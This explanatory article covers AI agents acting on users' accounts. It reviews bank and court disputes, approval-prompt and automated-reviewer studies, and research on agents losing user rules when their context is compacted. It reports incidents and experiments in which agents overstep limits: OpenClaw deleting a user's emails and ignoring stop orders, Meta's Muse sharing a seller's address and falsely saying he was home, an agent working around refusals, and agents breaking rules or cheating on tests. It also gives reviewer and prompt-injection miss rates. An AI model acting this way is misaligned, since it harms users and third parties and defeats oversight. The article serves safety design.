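Banks say they are protecting customers. Dimon warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents, and Wurster said Schwab wants control over how people log in and over their experience. The security argument is a good one, because an agent using a customer's login weakens checks meant to confirm that a person is present, and criminals could pass off their own bots as legitimate assistants. Banks also have trouble telling an agent that is following instructions from one that isn't. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut down affected accounts quickly and restore them afterwards.

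Banks could also lose money if agents manage their customers' cash. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, has warned that agents could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that would raise a customer's yearly interest from $10 to at least $330. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to The Paypers, paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

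The $47 billion figure holds only if banks would have to pay 3% on every one of those dollars, which is unlikely because people need some cash for bills and many never get around to moving the rest. But even a small part of that sum gives banks a reason to welcome a security rule that also keeps deposits where they are. Their security concerns may still be valid, but given that incentive, a total ban on payments by agents may be stricter than security requires.

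The rules on open banking are also unfinished. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share data free of charge with companies their customers authorized. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026, the bureau sent a proposed revision for White House review. The bureau still has to decide whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. Its decisions could make even read-only connections more expensive or harder for agents to get.

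### The case for a right to delegate

Supporters of agents point out that customers already have the right to do these things themselves. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, responded to the Axios report by distinguishing agents that customers have authorized from hackers' agents. He accepted that sharing a login may break a bank's terms, but said it was in no way a cyberattack and that banks should support user-authorized agents. He also suggested that banks could limit agents to read-only access, and called full access with the user's login a different category of risk.

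Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, arguing that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent isn't claiming any right of its own. A service could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available. It would have to disclose how it treats agents, and agents would have to disclose their purpose and who authorized them.

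By this standard, a bank that blocks every payment by an agent would have to explain why a $200 limit or a confirmation from the customer wouldn't be enough. But an agent that logs in with the customer's password without identifying itself also falls short, because the bank can't apply a narrower restriction to agents it can't recognize. Meta is reportedly developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If it works, banks will have less reason to treat every agent as an impostor.

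*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should decide whether an automated proxy can use someone's account. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have a proxy use privileges the account holder already has. The account holder must be able to revoke that authority, and the proxy must act as their representative and must not be able to do anything they couldn't.

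In this model, users and agent companies first invest in making an agent work well with a service, then bargain with the service over how to split the gains. If the service can block the agent, it can demand a larger share once they have spent their money. They expect this, so they invest too little. If users decide whether the agent gets access, the agent company has too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm falls on the service and on other people.

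Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. An agent that meets verifiable standards for things like security, auditing and revocation gets protected access, and the service may refuse any agent that doesn't. In their simulations this works better than leaving the decision entirely to either side, but they chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism, so the result is little evidence of how it would work at any actual bank. Much would also depend on who sets the standard, since banks could lobby for one that almost no agent can meet.

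For bank accounts, certification seems better than either an unlimited right to share passwords or a permanent ban. An agent with its own credential, a low payment limit and a record the bank can check would give customers much of the convenience with far less risk. Until banks offer that, the closest alternatives are a read-only connection for advice and a capped card for purchases.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

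The main court case on whether people have the right to send an agent into their accounts is about shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was logging in to Amazon customers' accounts and placing orders for them. Amazon said this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The digital rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity's appeal (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

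On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return directions for using the site. The user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the agent's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law.

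The ruling doesn't establish a general right to delegate. It concerned only a preliminary order and the two hacking laws, and it left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. The judges also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly. Users therefore can't assume that the ruling covers an agent running in its maker's cloud.

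On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them.

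Amazon has blocked Muse. Constantin reports that the block began on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also complains that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, which is more a commercial objection than a security one. Delta and Yelp have shut agents out too. The August ruling that Perplexity probably didn't break a hacking law doesn't oblige any website to let an agent in.

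## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A $200 card limit caps what the shop owner can lose, but within that limit the agent still chooses what to buy. The owner therefore also has to decide which of the actions a credential allows should wait for their approval. The usual tool is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. There are three main alternatives to asking every time:

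| Arrangement | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before every action | The user, as each action comes up | The user tires and stops reading |
| Rules set in advance | The user, before the task | A rule also covers cases the user didn't think of |
| Review by another model | A second model, as each action comes up | It misses some harmful actions |
| Free action in an isolated environment | Whoever sets up the environment | The agent can't do work that needs real accounts |

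Many products combine these approaches. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its coding agent applies the user's own rules first, then has a second model check most of the actions those rules don't settle.

### What products offered in mid-2026

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. Three aims recur in the proposals: little work for the user, rules with an exact formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. No system achieves all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

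They also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. These were better at letting users change permissions, but mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users had little control over. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.

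Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but with it on, the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the request as not needing approval. An unsent draft does little harm, but users could only prevent this by blocking the tool. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no way to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it.

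Anthropic has since made model review the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, starting 14 August, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. An owner can check what a setting does now by asking the agent to do something harmless that the setting should cover and seeing whether an approval prompt appears.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

The main objection to asking for approval every time is that people stop reading the prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites as evidence that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. The company's August figure is 97%.

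Neither figure by itself shows that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user ought to refuse 70 of them. A user who judges every request correctly approves 93%, but so does one who refuses 70 at random and catches only about five of the bad ones. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

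A better test is to plant a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. People may do better on real projects, since the testers had none of their own code at stake. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing approval prompts with its own reviewer, but 13.6% is low even allowing for both caveats.

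Developers' own accounts also suggest that they don't always read permission prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In that group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate how careful they are, so the real figures may be worse. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

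The same respondents are more careful when a request looks risky. Of them, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do the same for unexpected requests. This is a good reason to show fewer prompts and save them for consequential actions. Salerno and colleagues also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

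### Yan's experiment with a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three of the arrangements directly. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same scripted assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

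The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was traveling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

In the per-action group, participants allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. In the automated review group, a model had screened the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside those categories ran automatically.

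| | Per-action approval (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most of the required actions. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. After adjustment,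 the rules group was 12.9 seconds faster than the per-action group, with an interval from 46.3 seconds faster to 20.6 seconds slower.

The automated reviewer in this study sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants. Real reviewers sometimes let such actions through, and the study's result doesn't include the harm that can cause. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so an owner's sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection they have.

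Even the best of these approval rates would let a lot through. Suppose the shop's agent makes three overreaching requests a day and the owner approves each with a probability of 40.3%. On average, 3 × 0.403 = 1.2 of them pass every day. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.403)³ ≈ 79%

At the 66.8% rate, people would approve two a day on average, and the chance of approving at least one would be about 96%. Real decisions aren't independent, because some people approve nearly everything and others refuse nearly everything. That lowers the chance of at least one approval for a typical group of users, but leaves the average of 1.2 unchanged.

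### Why people's own rules blocked less

Most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. So a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

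Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the $35 airport ride the user wanted. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, but people couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of 35 chose it. Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would send back to them before they choose it.

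The experiment doesn't prove that writing rules makes people worse at judging requests, although the 66.8% approval rate seems to suggest it. The analysis was exploratory, and the groups didn't answer the same set of prompts. Everyone in the other two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, but people with their own rules saw only those they had marked "ask". Anyone wary enough to choose "never" for private information was excluded from that count, so the people who remained were more permissive.

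When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people with their own rules who saw the prompt approved it (73.9%), compared with 35.3% under per-action approval. In the whole group of 35, the assistant read the messages of 19 people (54.3%), including two whose rules allowed it automatically. Using that figure cuts the gap by about half.

The overall blocking rate avoids this problem because it counts all seven actions for every participant. Its weakness is that Yan added people to the group with its own rules after the random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people from the original random sample, that group's blocking rate was still 25.0 percentage points lower than the per-action group's (interval 9.8 to 40.2), though it had just 16 members. This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement as tested protected people less, but it doesn't show whether the cause was writing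 the rules, the broad categories or something else about the design.

Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. Under per-action approval, 88.2% of people allowed the call to the airport, and many travelers would welcome it. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

### The Muse keyboard sale

A rule that clearly applies can still let an agent do more than the user intended. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's assistant Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace messages. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of what followed. A buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard, and Muse agreed on a price with him and gave him Robb's address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there.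 Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but Robb wasn't home and didn't know about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later he got an apology that also appeared to come from Robb.

Robb first said he had never agreed to any of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that, after going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had offered him a choice between allowing messages to buyers once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer. Meta said it found no breach of his privacy settings, and Mint reports that the company promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

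Robb and Meta can both be right. He gave permission to send messages, but he intended Muse to answer buyers' questions. A message can also accept a price, reveal where someone lives or falsely tell a stranger that the seller is at home. Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap among developers. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. In both cases the agent stayed within its permission but went beyond what the user wanted.

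A better rule for Robb would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard but made it ask before agreeing to a price, giving out an address or arranging a visit. As reported, the prompt only let him approve one message or all of them. People also tend to see an "always" button in the middle of a task, when they are thinking about the current message and not later ones. Usman had no say in the arrangement and thought he was talking to Robb throughout. Robb has since suggested labeling such messages "Sent By Muse".

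### Review by another model

Automated review aims to check, without interrupting the user, whether the user intended an action that the agent has permission to take. In Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls auto mode, actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project go ahead without review. A second model checks the rest against what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This makes it less likely to approve an action because of planted text or the agent's own justifications.

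The review has two stages. A quick filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | Harmful action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
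| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so it can make the same error as the agent it is checking. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

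Later results look better. In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the person had approved. People stopped six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the rate to about 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing, though a careful owner might add more. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, improvements cut the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

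Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the current ones.

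Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The strongest reason to use a reviewer is that many people already work without permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is a big improvement for those users, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems right. The shop owner could let a reviewer handle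 the many small commands in a repair and still decide personally whether the repair goes live.

### Free action in an isolated environment

An owner can also avoid most prompts by having the agent work where its mistakes don't matter. The shop's agent could edit a copy of the code and run commands without asking, in a container with no credentials or internet access. The owner would then review the finished change once before merging it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

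Much useful work, however, needs access to systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Isolation therefore suits writing and testing a repair, but not applying it.

### Sorting ten actions

The developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues judged requests partly by whether they could undo the action, how far it reached and whether it fitted the task. The shop owner can use the same criteria to choose an arrangement for each kind of action. The table assumes the original request, "find out why the site is down and fix it":

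| Action | Can the owner undo it? | What it affects | Does it fit the request? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the server logs | Nothing to undo, though the agent keeps the text in its context | The shop's data | Yes | Allow |
| Run tests in a container | Yes | Nothing outside the container | Yes | Allow |
| Edit a working copy of the code | Yes, through git | That copy | Yes | Allow, then review before merging |
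| Restart the web server | Mostly | Customers, briefly | Yes | Allow, since the site is already down |
| Put the repair on the live site | Usually, by restoring the old version | All customers | Yes | Ask |
| Buy a larger database plan | Depends on the provider | The shop's money | Probably | Ask, showing the price |
| Email customers about the outage | No | Other people | Not requested | Ask, showing the text and recipients |
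| Delete old order records | Only from a backup | The business and its customers | Doubtful | Never; the owner does it if necessary |
| Read bank transactions | No | Private data | No | Never |
| Try another access key found on the laptop | Depends on what the key opens | Unknown | No | Never |

Only three of the ten actions lead to a prompt, and in each case the owner might reasonably say yes or no. If the answer would always be the same, a prompt just gives the owner a chance to click the wrong button. Many of Yan's participants made this mistake with private information. In the earlier example, if "never" rules blocked two of the three overreaching requests a day, the average number that get through would drop from 1.2 to 0.4 a day.

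The last two columns depend on the request. Reading bank transactions is necessary for matching invoices but irrelevant to fixing a broken website. A permanent rule can't cover both cases, so the owner needs separate rules for each kind of job, as with credentials.

"Never" rules work best when the credential itself enforces them. A rule typed into the chat is much weaker, since during a long task an agent can lose even an instruction to confirm first. Software that translates plain-language rules into restrictions on tools isn't fully reliable either. In a simulation, Yan's version, which used a model to sort tools into categories, failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

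The remaining prompts should make the consequences plain. Robb learned very little from "Send message", but he would probably have stopped if the prompt had read "accept this offer and send the buyer your home address". Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether and how the user can reverse an action. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it.

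Refusals need to be clear as well. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer route without working around the block, and it brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An owner who refuses a request to use a different cloud key should also tell the agent not to look for any other key, because a bare "no" rules out only the one it asked about.

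## Keeping instructions in force when the agent's context is shortened

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw that she ran on a Mac mini, started deleting anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it removed hundreds of emails. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which she ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. According to Tom's Hardware, she eventually ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

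Yue said that her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her own diagnosis, and outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the summary the agent worked from. Yue wasn't sure it was the full explanation either, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. Her diagnosis is still plausible, because researchers have since made agents fail in the same way.

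The same setup had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). If compaction was the cause, that test couldn't have revealed the problem, because a small inbox doesn't fill the context window.

### What happens when the context window fills up

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex handles a long task. Most popular coding agents do much the same:

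1. The context grows with every message, file and command output, and the harness keeps track of its length in tokens.
2. When the length crosses a threshold, the harness starts compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the window.
3. The harness sends the history to the model and asks for a summary.
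4. The harness starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the history. It also includes the system prompt, a block of general instructions that it sends with every call to the model.
5. The agent carries on from there. At the next compaction, the model summarizes a context that begins with the previous summary, so a rule missing from the first summary will be missing from the second too, unless someone has restated it.

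The full transcript usually stays on disk, but the harness no longer sends it to the model. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that if Claude Fable 5 wrote a new 100,000-token summary from an 800,000-token transcript for every query, each query would cost $13 and writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Claude Code and OpenCode can first free some space by clearing out bulky tool results, but they still have to summarize if the task runs long enough.

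*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summarizing histories of 100,000 tokens shortened them by a factor of 182 on average, to roughly a page of text. The length of the summary hardly depended on the length of the history. One model wrote about 530 tokens to summarize 10,000 and about 630 to summarize 100,000. The summary of a long task therefore has to leave out far more, which could include a user's one-sentence rule.

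### Why files survive and spoken rules may not

Suppose the shop owner types, "Don't touch the orders table, and ask me before you restart the database," and the agent starts repairing the website. After three hours of work, its context window fills up.

| What the context contained | Where else it exists | If the summary leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent changed | Files and git history | The agent reads it again |
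| Test results | Nowhere, but the tests still exist | The agent runs them again |
| Server errors | Log files | The agent reads them again |
| "Don't touch the orders table" | Nowhere the agent normally looks | The agent doesn't know the rule exists |
| The owner's refusal of an earlier request | Nowhere the agent normally looks | The agent may try the same thing again |

The goal usually stays in the summary because the agent can't continue without it. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without a prohibition, but it may then do something it was told not to do.

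Their evidence comes partly from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions between real users and agents. They took 44 sessions in which compaction had occurred, had a model extract 269 instructions that still applied, and checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries preserved 81% overall, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
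|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and models did the extracting and judging. A second judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

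These figures cover one compaction, and a long task may have several. If a rule survives each one with probability r, it survives k of them with probability

rᵏ

Instructions about what to leave alone have a survival rate of r = 0.632, so the chance that such an instruction survives is about 40% after two compactions, 25% after three and 10% after five. The formula probably underestimates survival, since a rule kept in one summary may be more likely to be kept in the next. But owners often give several rules, and with four at this rate, the chance that all of them survive the first compaction is about 16%.

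### How many rules go missing

Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate, 17% on average. They studied side constraints, their term for instructions that limit how the agent may pursue the user's goal without changing the goal itself. They inserted 15 such rules, one at a time, into 50 long transcripts each of chat, tool use and research. After compaction, a judging model checked whether the rule was still there.

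Later work, including that of Salle and colleagues, correctly cites the 17% as the rate at which user constraints survive, but it is an average of very different results. Two simple methods, one of which just keeps the last five turns, preserved almost none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model tested, preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Most of the tests used open models. The researchers built the chat and tool-use transcripts by joining separate conversations on similar topics, and the constraint appeared only once, at the beginning.

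The team also tested 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, using the original coding sessions. No method preserved more than 28.6% of them. The model still picked the compliant option in at least 80% of follow-up questions, probably because the rules often matched what it would have done anyway, or because traces of them remained in the context.

The 81% survival rate from SWE-chat is probably a better guide to current commercial coding agents, because it comes from summaries written during real use. For prohibitions, however, the rate is closer to 63%.

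Salle and colleagues also ran a controlled test of repeated compaction. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, but the summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth.

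On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. This difference may explain some of the rise in omissions between the first and tenth compaction. At the lowest threshold tested, Opus compacted about five times per run and the GPT models 15 to 28 times, so the later averages consist mostly of GPT results. The experiment also forced compaction much earlier than usual, at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Two of the three models have windows of about a million tokens, so their users would ordinarily see fewer compactions.

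### What agents do once a rule is gone

A missing rule does no harm unless the agent has a reason to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when the agent does have a reason. In one scenario, a company rule forbids sending email outside the company. The agent does other work, the harness compacts the context, and the user then asks the agent to send a document to an outside lawyer. Five of the nine tasks involved company rules that a model couldn't guess, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four involved things models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

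Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models under seven conditions. No model broke a rule while the original text of the rules was in the context. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, based on 189 episodes (27 per model), and ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Nearly all of the increase came from company rules, for which violations rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety norms. An agent that refuses to do something obviously dangerous may therefore still break company rules.

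Chen also checked that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in a long context that hadn't been compacted. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes, and when he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%. The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. An owner who picks a careful model for the agent may lose much of the benefit if a different model writes the summaries.

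Chen deliberately made the compaction aggressive, so the 30% headline figure is not a forecast for any particular product. The violation rate was 7% with a limit of 300 words, which preserved 88% of the rules. It rose to 28% with a limit of 15 words, which preserved 23%. But the failure also occurred in existing agent frameworks. In LangGraph, for example, DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 0% to 65% over 20 runs.

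Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's case more closely. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. In one session, the summary left out that rule and described the task as *deleting* promotional email and spam. When the simulated user told it to continue, the agent deleted ten messages. None of the 100 sessions had a deletion before compaction, and 30 had at least one afterwards. The sessions were not fully independent, because they continued from 20 summaries, each used with five different wordings of "keep going".

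In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed rules from the summaries. They tested five models on simulated office and technical work, such as undoing a faulty software release. In that task, the agent was supposed to prepare the change and wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary left out the need for approval, the agent made the change itself. The study shows what happens when rules disappear, but does not measure how often real summaries lose them.

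The three studies can be compared by whether the rule was in the context:

| Test | Violations with the rule present | Violations with the rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, compacted contexts, five models | 0% of 90 | 38% of 315 |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 8% of 25 | 37% of 75 |
| Ying and colleagues, ten kinds of work | 0% of 250 | 62% of 250 |
| Ying and colleagues, four of those ten | 0% of 100 | 87% of 100 |

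The 87% comes from the four kinds of work that had already produced the most violations. In the other six, the rate ranged from 20% to 68%, so 62% is the fairer summary. Despite the zeros, agents that could see the rules sometimes broke them. In an earlier part of the same study, covering six other kinds of work, they did so in 9.3% of 300 runs in which they had the chance.

We can roughly estimate the shop's risk by combining two of these results. If a summary loses a prohibition 36.8% of the time, and an agent without the rule breaks it 38% of the time in situations where it applies, the risk per compaction is 0.368 × 0.38, or about 14%. The two numbers come from different models and tasks, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. The risk is still too high for anything the owner couldn't undo. An outsider can raise it by planting text that causes the summary to omit a rule.

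### Why good test scores can hide the loss

A developer who tests compaction by checking whether the agent still finishes its work may find nothing wrong. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold on three demanding benchmarks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when its context was compacted often, but the drop was clear on only one benchmark.

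The scores held up because benchmarks of this kind have a fixed goal and let the agent save its progress in files. In the program-rebuilding test, the score was the share of automated tests that the finished program passed. Those tests measure how the program behaves, so the score doesn't show whether the agent wrote it by downloading the original from the internet. An agent that ignores the rules might score higher. For example, Yue's agent would have scored well on a test that measured only how many old emails it removed.

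In the runs where agents cheated on benchmarks, they had started before the first compaction, so these results don't show that losing rules causes cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead lead to the loss of rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

An owner therefore learns little from a successful trial run about whether the agent followed its rules. A trial should be long enough to trigger compaction, and it should give the agent a reason to break a rule where doing so would be harmless. For example, the owner could have the shop's agent clean up a copy of the database with one table marked off limits, then check whether that table changed.

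### Getting a written rule to last

The best place for a written rule is somewhere the harness never summarizes. Chen gave three models the same five company rules through four different channels and measured how much compaction increased the violation rate:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
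| User instruction in the conversation | 50 points |

The system message did so well because the harness kept it intact. Many products let users add custom instructions or a rules file, but these may not become part of the system message. The memory entries in Chen's test were loaded into the conversation, where compaction could remove them. After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved her approval rule to memory as a "hard rule". The saved rule would help in a long session only if the harness reloaded it after each compaction.

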